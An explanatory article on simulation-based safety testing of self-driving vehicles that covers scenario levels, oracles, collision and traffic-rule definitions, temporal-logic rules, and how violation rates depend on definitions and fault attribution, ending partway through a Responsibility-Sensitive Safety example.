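# Safety violations in simulated tests of self-driving vehicles, and what violation rates show about generalisation

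## How a self-driving vehicle is tested in simulation

Simulation-based testing of self-driving vehicles means running the driving software in a computer model of roads and traffic and checking whether the car behaves safely. Researchers call the vehicle under test the *ego vehicle*. The software that drives it is the *driving system*, which many papers call the ADS (automated driving system) or autopilot. Every other simulated road user is a *background vehicle*, or NPC (non-player character, a term from video games). A run contains a *safety violation* if the ego vehicle hits something or breaks another safety criterion the testers have set. The *violation rate* is the share of runs with a violation.

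Testing a self-driving vehicle's safety on public roads is slow because serious events are rare. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a convincing statistical demonstration of safety would take more than 11 billion miles of driving. In a simulator, testers can stage rare events as often as they like without anyone getting hurt.

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Draft UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, is still going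 through the treaty procedure. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

Most driving systems are a chain of four modules, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). Perception uses these data to locate lanes, signals and other road users. Planning predicts how the others will move and chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. In some newer systems, called *end-to-end*, a single neural network handles perception, planning and control. A test of the whole vehicle depends only on how the car moves, so the same test can serve both designs.

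### From a situation to a test case

A test begins with a type of situation, or *scenario class*. One of the most common is the cut-in, in which a slower car moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane, a short way ahead of it. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels for describing such a situation, and later work has largely kept its terms.

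| Level | What the description contains | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | Words | A slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle on a straight road |
| Logical scenario | A range of values for each parameter | Ego speed 20–30 m/s, other car 5–15 m/s, gap 10–60 m |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Ego speed 20 m/s, other car 10 m/s, gap 20 m |

Scenarios are described at functional, logical and concrete levels because experts who discuss hazards need plain language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges, and simulators need numbers. A logical scenario may also include how often each value occurs in real traffic, or a condition that links parameters, such as requiring the car that cuts in to be the slower one. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) notes that some researchers add a fourth,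 "abstract" level between the functional and the logical. The word "concrete" has also caused some confusion, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete in their attributes from those that are concrete down to the trajectories.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes functional and logical scenarios as spaces of possible situations, and a concrete scenario as a single point in such a space. With steps of 1 m/s and 1 m, the ranges in the table contain 11 × 11 × 51 = 6,171 concrete cut-ins, and halving the steps gives 44,541. Varying the weather or road shape, or adding a second background vehicle, would multiply the number again. Testers therefore run only a selection of the possible scenarios, and the violation rate depends on how they choose it.

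A concrete scenario does not specify what the ego vehicle will do, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out, so its outcome is open. Menzel and colleagues turn the scenario into a *test case* by adding the behaviour that testers expect of the ego vehicle and the equipment on which the test will run.

The values that belong in the ranges depend on the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes in the ODD limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as road and traffic features that must be present or absent. Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an automated valet parking system, which parks a car by itself, may drive at no more than 30 km/h, the manufacturer picks the relevant scenarios from an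 official list to fit the system's domain, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The cut-in in the table happens at 72 km/h, so it is irrelevant to a valet-parking system. Li and colleagues use the term *false rejection* for failing a vehicle on a test like this, which demands more than the vehicle can do under the conditions of its design.

### One run, step by step

Once every value is fixed, the test case goes to the simulator. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, a testing platform built on the widely used simulator CARLA. The test case specifies the ego vehicle's start and destination, a series of waypoints for each background vehicle, the region of the map, the weather and the timing of the traffic lights. One function sets up this scene and loads the driving system. A second function then advances the simulation in small steps.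 At each step, the driving system receives data on the current situation and returns its control actions, the simulator moves everything forward, and the platform logs the step number, the simulated time, the states of the ego vehicle, other road users and traffic lights, and the driving system's internal records.

Li and colleagues write the same exchange as two functions. Let $q_i$ be the state of the ego vehicle at step $i$ (its position, speed and so on) and $s_i$ the state of everything around it. Then

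$$q_{i+1} = \pi_e(q_i, s_i), \qquad s_{i+1} = \pi_o(q_i, s_i).$$

The driving system supplies $\pi_e$, and the testers supply $\pi_o$. If the background vehicles follow a fixed script, $\pi_o$ depends on $s_i$ alone, and they keep to their paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If they are reactive, $\pi_o$ depends on $q_i$ as well, and they may brake or swerve in response. The finished run is the sequence $(q_0, s_0), \ldots, (q_n, s_n)$. (Li and colleagues reserve the word "scenario" for this sequence, the product of a test, whereas for Menzel and colleagues a scenario is the description that goes in.)

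In the last step, a rule or program called the *oracle* checks the logged sequence of states against each property under test and returns "pass" or "fail". Some oracles first compute a number, such as a distance, and compare it with a threshold. Li and colleagues count a run as successful only if every state satisfies the properties and the ego vehicle ends in one of its target states, so a car that never leaves the kerb fails even if it avoids collisions.

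In a simulated run of the cut-in, the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s on a straight road. At time zero, another car is 20 m ahead in the same lane, measured bumper to bumper, and moving at a constant 10 m/s. The test case sets these conditions and scripts the other car's motion. The driving system determines how the ego vehicle responds. It reacts after 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² until the two speeds match, and then follows at 10 m/s. The log below has a row for every half second and an extra row for the moment when the speeds match.

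| Time (s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Other car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 20 | 10 | 20.00 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 15.00 |
| 1.00 | 17 | 10 | 10.75 |
| 1.50 | 14 | 10 | 8.00 |
| 2.00 | 11 | 10 | 6.75 |
| 2.17 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

During the half-second reaction time, the ego vehicle approaches at a relative speed of 10 m/s, which closes the gap by 5 m. Braking at 6 m/s² to remove that speed difference closes it by another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.33 m. The smallest gap is therefore 20 − 5 − 8.33 = 6.67 m, so there is no collision. Whether the run was also safe depends on the criterion.

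### Closed loop and open loop

This run was *closed-loop* because the ego vehicle's braking at 0.5 s changed the gap at 1 s, which was the input to the next decision. In *open-loop* evaluation, the driving system plans a path from a recording of a real drive but never carries out the plan. Testers score the plan, traditionally by its distance from the human driver's path. If the recording shows a cut-in and the system plans to brake far too late, the next frame still shows the human driver's gap, because the human braked in time. The system loses some points for distance, but its late braking has no further consequences.

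Open-loop evaluation is still attractive because it is fast and gives nearly the same result every time, while closed-loop tests in CARLA can take hours per model and vary from run to run. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results to check whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores. They found no significant correlation between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop score across seven driving systems, and the system with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that scores a four-second plan on collisions, staying on the road and progress, did much better. Its ranking of eight systems had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, eight systems is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed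 in places. The most cautious system came third in NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises driving too slowly.

A test can also rank models correctly but be far off about how often they succeed. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used junction turns from three photorealistic simulators built from real driving data. Four leading models produced successful plans in 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM. When the same models had to drive turns in the simulators (closed loop), they passed 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient. Checks on software updates can be wrong in the same way. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), two release checks based on distance from the recorded path each approved 6 of 12 updated versions of the planner PlanTF. Every version they approved scored below the original in closed loop, three of them by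 a detectable margin.

The main reason, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that open-loop evaluation places the system in situations that an expert driver reached, while closed-loop evaluation places it in situations that its own driving produced. A small error puts the car in a slightly unusual position, where another error is more likely. Recordings cannot supply those positions. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, has a real half and a simulated half, but it allows closed-loop tests only in the simulated half because logged sensor data cannot respond to the car. Closed-loop results have weaknesses too, since they depend on the simulator's physics, the controller that executes the plan and sometimes chance. But open-loop violation rates omit the consequences of the system's own mistakes, which are much of what goes wrong.

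### Robustness and generalisation

People often quote violation rates as evidence that a driving system is robust or that it generalises, two properties that are easily confused. *Robustness* means that small changes have small effects. To test it, Li and colleagues recommend making small changes to a test case and checking that the effect is proportionate. In the cut-in, starting the other car at 19 m instead of 20 m reduces the smallest gap from 6.67 m to 5.67 m, which is a proportionate effect. But the oracle's verdict can change from pass to fail even when the driving barely changes. With the same reaction and braking, a starting gap of 13.5 m leaves 17 cm to spare, while one of 13.2 m ends in a collision at little more than 1 m/s.

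Gao and colleagues found a lack of robustness when they perturbed cars at the entry to a junction. Rotating the car by 4° made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. Two of the models failed only when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, and the third only when it pointed outwards. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

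*Generalisation* means that performance holds on unfamiliar cases. For the cut-in, these might be a motorcycle instead of a car, a wet road, or a town that was not in the training data. The models in *LaWanle* also had trouble generalising. Five of them had a "home" benchmark, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These five passed an average of 64% of the turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two. The advantage was uneven, since on one benchmark a model with no home among the three passed 57% of the turns, slightly more than a model developed on that benchmark.

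Training can improve a model's performance on unfamiliar cases but still leave it worse than on familiar ones. Gao and colleagues retrained part of a lane-keeping model in one simulator, and its pass rate on turns there rose from 19% to 76%. In two simulators not used for the retraining, the rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Testing only in the first simulator would have shown a large improvement, but not how much of it carried over to the others.

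### Two readings of one rate

If 30 of 100 runs end in a violation, the result is bad for the driving system. But many studies evaluate the *test generator*, the method that produces the test cases. Tang and colleagues describe the usual task as generating critical scenarios that lead to failures. *Drivora* supports such searches by altering test cases, running them, and keeping the promising ones, such as those in which the ego vehicle came closest to another car. Researchers usually consider a higher violation rate better for this kind of generator, so 30% may be a success. The rate always depends on both the driving system and the generator. It would fall if the system drove more carefully or rise if the generator staged more dangerous cut-ins.

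## Collisions and other yes-or-no violations

The rate also depends on what the oracle counts as a violation. Almost every list of violations begins with collisions. In a simulation, the ego vehicle collides with an object if their shapes overlap at some time step. Let $E_i$ be the area that the ego vehicle covers at step $i$, and $O_i^k$ the area that object $k$ covers at the same step. A run with steps $0$ to $n$ contains a collision if

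$$\exists\, i \in \{0, \ldots, n\}\;\; \exists\, k : \quad E_i \cap O_i^k \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if the two areas have a point in common for at least one step $i$ and at least one object $k$. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, used an equivalent condition to test Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They took the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any background vehicle during the run, and counted a collision if it was zero.

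Two testers can apply this definition to the same run and disagree, because it does not specify the shapes, the length of a time step or how to count violations.

### Details that change the count

Most tools replace each vehicle with a *bounding box*, a rectangle drawn around it. In the simulator openPASS, two objects have collided if their two-dimensional boxes intersect, according to Eclipse's *EventDetector* page. But cars have rounded corners, so the boxes can touch while the bodies are still apart. If a corner has a radius of 0.5 m, the bodywork ends 0.5 × (√2 − 1) = 0.21 m short of the corner of the box. Two such cars can pass corner to corner with 0.41 m between them and still count as colliding. If the box leaves out the wing mirrors, the test can miss a collision in which only a mirror is hit. Two-dimensional boxes also ignore height, so a car that drives under a raised barrier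 counts as hitting it.

Testers can instead rely on the simulator's own contact sensor. CARLA's *Sensors reference* describes a collision detector that reports each contact of the ego vehicle, the object it hit and the impulse. Such sensors can miss collisions and report false ones. *ICSFuzz* (2024) is a method for finding "ignored collisions", which happen in the simulation but go unreported. They seem to be rare in ordinary testing, at less than 0.03% of the collision scenarios found with an earlier tool, DriveFuzz. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, noticed that CARLA's maps can contain invisible objects, and that vehicles placed directly on the road may collide with them at the start of a run. They avoided these false collisions by starting vehicles slightly above the road and letting them drop.

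A geometric check on logged positions can also miss a contact that begins and ends between two steps. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, used their simulator's default step of 0.1 s for some tests. Suppose a car crosses the ego vehicle's path at 15 m/s, and its last 60 cm are still in the path when the ego vehicle's front bumper arrives. If the simulator lets the shapes pass through each other, they overlap for 0.6 / 15 = 0.04 s. With positions logged every 0.1 s, only 40% of such overlaps would appear in the log. Shorter steps reduce the problem but slow the simulation.

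One long contact can be recorded as many collisions. CARLA's detector produces one event per collision per frame, so a car that scrapes along a wall for two seconds at 20 frames per second generates 40 events. Cavaleri and colleagues report both total and *unique* collisions. They sort collisions into 968 possible types by the part of the car that was hit (8 options), the relative speed (11 bands) and the angle (11 bands). Ten similar rear-end collisions in one testing session would count as ten total collisions but one unique collision. Measuring the share of runs with a violation partly avoids this problem, because a run with 40 contact events still counts once.

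None of these definitions includes a minimum impact speed. In the cut-in from the previous section, a starting gap of 13.2 m leads to a bump at walking pace and a gap of 10.5 m leads to an impact at 5.8 m/s (21 km/h), but both count as failures. CARLA's detector has no adjustable settings, so testers who want to ignore light bumps must filter its output afterwards, for example by impulse. Foretellix's commercial software creates a zero-duration event for every collision its *Crash checker* detects. It also records the change in speed and a severity class from S0 to S3, so testers can report minor and serious collisions separately.

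Finally, the formula does not distinguish which vehicle hit the other. If another car runs into the ego vehicle while the ego vehicle waits at a red light, the shapes overlap just as they would if the ego vehicle had hit the other car. *ViSTA* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2021) makes an exception for collisions that were unavoidable and that the ego vehicle's own actions did not cause. Applying this exception requires judging who was responsible, which the positions of the shapes do not show.

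### Violations without a collision

A car can reach its destination without touching anything and still drive badly. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, criticise "weak oracles" that check only for arrival and collisions, since a car could pass them by jumping every red light if it happens not to crash. Testers therefore also check for other events. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, sort violations into three groups: safety violations, such as collisions and dangerous closeness; traffic-rule violations, such as speeding and leaving the proper lane; and driving-mission violations, such as failure to reach the destination.

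*Coming too close* means the distance between the ego vehicle and another object falls below a limit $c$. Wan and colleagues require the bounding boxes to stay at least $c$ apart at every moment. The cut-in run with a smallest gap of 6.67 m passes if $c$ is 5 m and fails if $c$ is 7 m. A fixed limit also doesn't adjust for speed. A car that stops 2 m behind another in a traffic queue would fail under either limit, while 7 m is very little at motorway speed. Piazzoni and colleagues treat a collision as an "immediate failure", but their experts can mark tailgating as a "non-conformity", which lets the car pass with conditions.

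*Leaving the road* means that some part of the ego vehicle is outside the area where cars may drive, and *crossing a solid line* means that the vehicle crosses a marking that the law forbids it to cross. In BehAVExplor, Cheng and colleagues count a violation as soon as the vehicle's bounding box touches an illegal line, such as a double yellow line or the edge of the kerb. CARLA's lane detector uses the space between the wheels, so it does not report a crossing when only the front bumper swings over the line. It also reads the lines from a road-description file, and if that file disagrees with the visible map, it can report that the vehicle crossed a line that does not appear on the road.

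*Speeding* and *running a red light* seem easier to define because the law already does so, but at every step the oracle still needs the speed limit for the current lane and the state of the traffic light that applies to the vehicle.

*Failing to move* has several definitions. Cheng and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both compare the car's last position with its destination. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public ranking of driving systems, end a route if the system takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. They also penalise a car that drives too slowly compared with nearby traffic. A car that freezes for a minute and then completes its journey would fail a 15-second rule but pass the destination test and the 180-second rule.

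### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Rules such as "never exceed the speed limit" concern a whole run, while the log contains single moments. *Temporal logic* connects the two. It adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements, so that a program can read a log and return a verdict on the run. The rule against speeding is one of the simplest:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(v \le v_{\text{limit}})$$

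Here $v$ is the speed of the ego vehicle and $v_{\text{limit}}$ is the speed limit of its current lane. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ (for "globally") means "at every moment of the run". The formula is false if the car exceeds the limit at even one step, so driving at 50.1 km/h for a tenth of a second in a 50 km/h zone is a violation. Testers who find this too strict have to build a tolerance into the rule.

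Red lights need a second operator. Sun and colleagues translated Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations, which prohibits vehicles from passing on red but lets them turn right if they do not hinder anyone. With shorter names for the variables, their rule for cars that are not turning right is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl((\textit{red} \land \textit{near} \land \lnot\, \textit{right}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(v < 0.5)\bigr).$$

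- *red* is true if the traffic light ahead is red.
- *near* is true if the stop line or junction is within a set distance ahead.
- *right* is true if the car is turning right.
- $\land$ means "and", $\lnot$ means "not", and $\rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ (for "finally") means "at some moment between now and three time steps from now".
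- $v < 0.5$ means that the speed is below 0.5 km/h, which in practice is a standstill.

The whole formula therefore requires a car that is not turning right to almost stop within three time steps whenever it comes close to a red light. If its speed over the next three steps is 6, 3 and 0.2 km/h, it has obeyed the rule at that moment. If it continues at 20 km/h, the formula is false for the entire run, however well the car drives afterwards. The language also has "until" and "next" operators, which are useful for rules about the order of events. Some tools use the same formulas to calculate a margin instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

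Laws are often imprecise, and translating them into precise formulas can change their meaning. Under Article 38, a car that has crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue. The article gives no time limit, so Sun and colleagues required the car to move within two time steps. The formula changes the rule for right turns on red more. The law allows a car to turn if the way is clear, but the formula requires it to start moving within two steps, so a cautious car that waits for green obeys the law but fails the check. A longer deadline would not solve this, because the formula would still require the car to move.

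Such checkers can cover a large part of the traffic code. Sun and colleagues specified 24 Chinese traffic laws, and a search for violations made Apollo break 14 of them. The search also produced 173 test cases with accidents. Some manoeuvres break more than one rule. In one of these tests, the car reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and crossed on red, which violated both the yellow-light and red-light rules. This run would count as two violations or one, depending on whether the count is of broken rules or of runs.

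In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law and found a violation of every one in tests of Apollo. Their generator searched for violations and needed to find only one per clause, so the result does not mean that Apollo breaks the law constantly. Because the clauses cover both trivial and deadly offences, they used a language model to score each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and from 0 to 4 for how often it occurs. They multiplied the two scores and divided by 4 to get a weight, which guided the search towards more serious offences. However, a potentially fatal but uncommon violation (severity 4, occurrence 1) gets a weight of 1, the same as a mild and very common one (severity 1, occurrence 4).

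### A four-part definition of "safety violation"

The effects of these choices are easy to see in a recent paper on test generation. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, present a generator called PToP. It chooses starting positions for 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in CARLA, and a second program then steers them during the run to provoke failures. The paper's "safety violation rate" is the proportion of test cases in which at least one of four things happens:

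1. The ego vehicle is involved in a collision with another vehicle.
2. It crosses a solid lane marking.
3. It drives through a red light.
4. It stands still for more than 15 seconds although a feasible path along its route exists.

Wan and colleagues class only the first as a safety violation. They class the second and third as traffic-rule violations and the fourth as a driving-mission violation, so the figure is a combined rate of collisions, offences and stoppages. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, because running a red light can kill someone and a car that stops in a live traffic lane risks a rear-end collision. But a car can cross a solid line by a few centimetres on an empty road, or wait too long behind an obstacle, without putting anyone in danger.

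Sometimes the safest available action counts as a violation. In one of the paper's case studies, another vehicle accelerates and merges into the ego vehicle's lane at close range. The ego vehicle steers slightly to the right to avoid it and crosses a solid line. This run adds as much to the violation rate as a collision would have.

The clause on standing still depends on what "feasible" means. Many red lights last longer than 15 seconds. If a path is feasible whenever nothing blocks it, a car at such a light must violate either the fourth clause by waiting or the third by driving on. Liang and colleagues presumably mean a path that is legal as well as clear, as in their example, where the ego vehicle stays behind two crashed cars although it could have continued in the right-hand lane.

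The collision clause has a more serious gap. It mentions only "another vehicle", while elsewhere the paper lists vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as separate kinds of road user. In three of the paper's six case studies, the ego vehicle hits cyclists. All three are violations if a bicycle counts as a vehicle, as it often does in traffic law. Otherwise only one is, because the car behind runs into the ego vehicle after it has braked sharply and hit the cyclist.

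Taken literally, the definition's word "vehicle" excludes pedestrians, so a run in which the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian would pass, provided that the ego vehicle crosses no solid line, obeys the lights and does not stand still for too long. In the last case study, the light turns green while a pedestrian is still crossing diagonally, and the ego vehicle accelerates towards them. Liang and colleagues call the situation "highly dangerous" and include it among their violation cases, but it is a near miss, which none of the four clauses covers. The program may well check for more than the printed definition covers. CARLA's collision detector reports contact with any kind of object, so an oracle that used its output unfiltered would also count collisions with pedestrians and lamp posts.

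Even when the definition of a violation is fixed, some of its clauses cannot apply in every town. The Apollo versions of two of the paper's four towns have no working traffic lights, so Apollo cannot run a red light there. A third town has roads without lane markings, where no car can cross a solid line. Differences between these towns' violation rates may therefore come partly from the maps.

### How other lists compare

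The four-part list is one of many, as the following table shows.

| Source | Collision with | Lines | Signals and speed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Another vehicle | Solid lines | Red lights | Standing still for over 15 s despite a feasible path |
| Cheng and colleagues (BehAVExplor) | Background vehicles | Illegal lines, including kerbs | Not included | Failure to reach the destination |
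| Cavaleri and colleagues | Another vehicle | Not included | Red lights, stop signs and speeding, counted separately | Not included |
| Naziri and Stocco | Vehicles, pedestrians, and things beyond the road such as poles | Not included | Not included | Not included |

All four include collisions between vehicles but agree on little else. Naziri and Stocco list the fewest event types but define a collision most broadly. Cavaleri and colleagues tested several self-driving vehicles together, with no simulated pedestrians, so their narrower collision rule fits their tests. The same rule is harder to justify in tests where a generator steers cyclists and pedestrians towards the ego vehicle.

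Definitions can also change within a single project. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and static objects, running red lights, running stop signs and driving off the road. Version 2.1 adds failing to yield to emergency vehicles, failing to maintain a minimum speed, and taking more than four minutes in certain situations where the vehicle is blocked. A driving system could therefore have more infractions in the newer version simply because that version counts more kinds of infraction.

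Researchers comparing two methods can avoid some of these problems by counting only the events that both methods cover. Liang and colleagues did this when they compared PToP with another generator, TARGET. They counted collisions, lane departures and standing still, but not red-light violations. This makes the comparison fairer, but the counts no longer match the paper's main violation rate.

### The same runs under different lists

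An invented example shows how much the list matters. Two driving systems, A and B, each complete the same 100 test cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, no run contains more than one kind of event.

| What happened in the run | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a motor vehicle | 6 | 10 |
| Hit a cyclist | 3 | 4 |
| Hit a pedestrian | 1 | 2 |
| Hit a pole | 1 | 0 |
| Crossed a solid line | 9 | 3 |
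| Ran a red light | 4 | 1 |
| Stood still for over 15 s despite a feasible path | 5 | 0 |
| Exceeded the speed limit | 6 | 2 |
| None of these | 65 | 78 |

The violation rates below all come from these runs, and only the list of events changes.

| Events that count as violations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with motor vehicles | 6% | 10% |
| All collisions | 11% | 16% |
| The four-part definition, if a bicycle is not a vehicle | 24% | 14% |
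| The four-part definition, if a bicycle is a vehicle | 27% | 18% |
| All events in the first table | 35% | 22% |

System A's rate rises almost sixfold from the first row to the last. A looks safer in the first two rows because it has fewer collisions. B looks safer in the other three because it commits fewer offences and never gets stuck, although it hits twice as many pedestrians as A. Under the narrow reading of the four-part definition, only 6 of A's 24 violations are collisions, compared with 10 of B's 14.

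Someone who knows only that A scored 24% and B 14% cannot work out any of this. Reporting a separate count for each type of event would solve the problem with almost no extra work, since the simulator has already recorded them. CARLA's leaderboard, for example, saves a file for each route that lists collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and static objects separately, along with red lights, stop signs and other infractions. A reader who disagrees with a paper's list of violations can use files like these to recalculate the rate with a different list.

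## Which violations count against the vehicle

Counting each type of event separately still treats all collisions alike, including those no driver could have prevented. Suppose the other car in the cut-in moves over only 3 m ahead of the ego vehicle. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, the gap closes in 0.3 s, before a driving system that needs 0.5 s to react can brake. The oracle returns "fail", but this result does not show how well the system drives.

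In other collisions, a background vehicle is to blame, as when a car runs into an ego vehicle waiting at a red light. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes two more such crashes that earlier testing tools had reported as violations. In one, a car changes lanes abruptly just in front of the ego vehicle, which brakes but cannot stop in time. In the other, a car runs a red light at high speed and hits the ego vehicle, which is crossing on green.

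### How common these collisions are

Li and colleagues, who regard such cases as a main source of false rejection, collected counts from several studies. The count for the test generator AV-Fuzzer comes from DiaVio (2024), which shares some researchers with *DynNPC*. The count for DriveFuzz comes from the TM-fuzzer paper (Lin and colleagues, 2024). Two more come from Huai and colleagues (2023) and Yang and colleagues (2025). The count for CARLA's leaderboard comes from the group's own study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025).

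| Tests | What controlled the background vehicles | Collisions | Not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huai and colleagues | Constant speed from random starting points | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | A generator that takes the ego vehicle's position into account | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz | Paths fixed in advance | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| CARLA leaderboard, ordinary traffic | CARLA's own autopilot | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |
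| Yang and colleagues | Policies trained by trial and error | 256–290 | 5.9–36.7% |

The shares vary too much to support a general estimate. The studies tested different driving systems, and the analysts used their own criteria for blame. Some also had an interest in the result, since TM-fuzzer is a rival to DriveFuzz, and DiaVio's developers later built a rival to AV-Fuzzer. But even the lower shares are large enough to matter. Removing the collisions analysts blamed on others would cut AV-Fuzzer's total from 192 to 41.

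Attributing fault can also change which driving system looks best. CARLA's leaderboard deducts the same points for a collision no matter who caused it. Of the four systems Li and colleagues tested there, Transfuser had the second-highest score but was at fault in the most collisions in ordinary traffic.

Testers have four main ways to separate the vehicle's own failures from other violations. They can discard runs in which other road users broke the rules, apply a rule about fault, compare the vehicle with a reference driver, or show that a safe manoeuvre existed.

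### Discarding runs in which others broke the rules

The simplest filter removes every run in which a background vehicle broke a traffic law. The temporal-logic formulas in the previous section can detect these runs, because they work for any vehicle whose speed and position are logged. The filter also matches a common assumption about what to expect of a vehicle in a test. Li and colleagues expect a vehicle to be safe under "nominal" conditions, which include all other road users obeying the law.

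Avoiding such runs altogether is more efficient. In *DynNPC*, background vehicles choose their manoeuvres during the run and obey the traffic lights. By default, a vehicle may slow down in front of the ego vehicle only if it is at least 30 m ahead, and a vehicle behind may not accelerate beyond the ego vehicle's speed. Lu and colleagues compared DynNPC with four other generators and found that it raised the share of violations caused by the ego vehicle by 125% on average. Li and colleagues suggest a design in which the ego vehicle must always give way, so it is responsible for avoiding a collision as long as the other vehicles follow the rules of the road. One study in the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* allowed only rear-end collisions caused by the ego vehicle, which removed the need to determine liability.

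However, a background vehicle's rule-breaking is a poor reason to discard a finished run. A background car may be doing 52 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when the ego vehicle runs a red light and hits it. Discarding that run would hide a serious failure because of an offence that made no practical difference. Many real drivers also speed, tailgate and cut in, so a self-driving vehicle needs to be safe around them too.

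### Applying an at-fault rule

An at-fault rule is based on the circumstances of the collision itself. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) lists conditions that various researchers require before holding the ego vehicle at least partly responsible: the object it hit was in front of it, the object was within range of its sensors, or the ego vehicle was moving at the time.

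nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software, has a more detailed rule. A collision counts against the ego vehicle if it hits a stationary object or strikes a moving one with its front. A side collision counts only if the ego vehicle was straddling lanes or outside the drivable area. Collisions do not count if the ego vehicle was standing still or if a moving vehicle hit it from behind.

A program can apply such rules quickly, but the results are sometimes wrong, in both directions. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it, the rule does not count the collision against the ego vehicle, even though its needless braking led to the crash. If another car cuts in 3 m ahead and the front of the ego vehicle hits it, the rule counts a collision that no driver in the ego vehicle's position could have avoided.

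Conditions about sensors can also excuse a driving system's own poor perception. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable only if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames before impact. This sensibly excludes a collision with a cyclist who was hidden behind a van. But if "detected" refers to the output of the car's own perception software, losing sight of a visible cyclist for 7 of those frames would also make the collision "unavoidable".

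### Who created the danger: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a more systematic way to assign blame. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines how much distance a car needs to keep and then asks who reduced the gap below that distance. For one car following another, the safe distance is

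$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- $b_r$ is the braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking that the front car might do.

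The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

For the cut-in, let the response time be 0.5 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the ego vehicle's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². With the ego vehicle at 20 m/s and the other car at 10 m/s, the safe distance is

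$$10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{10^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.13 - 6.25 \approx 59\ \text{m}.$$

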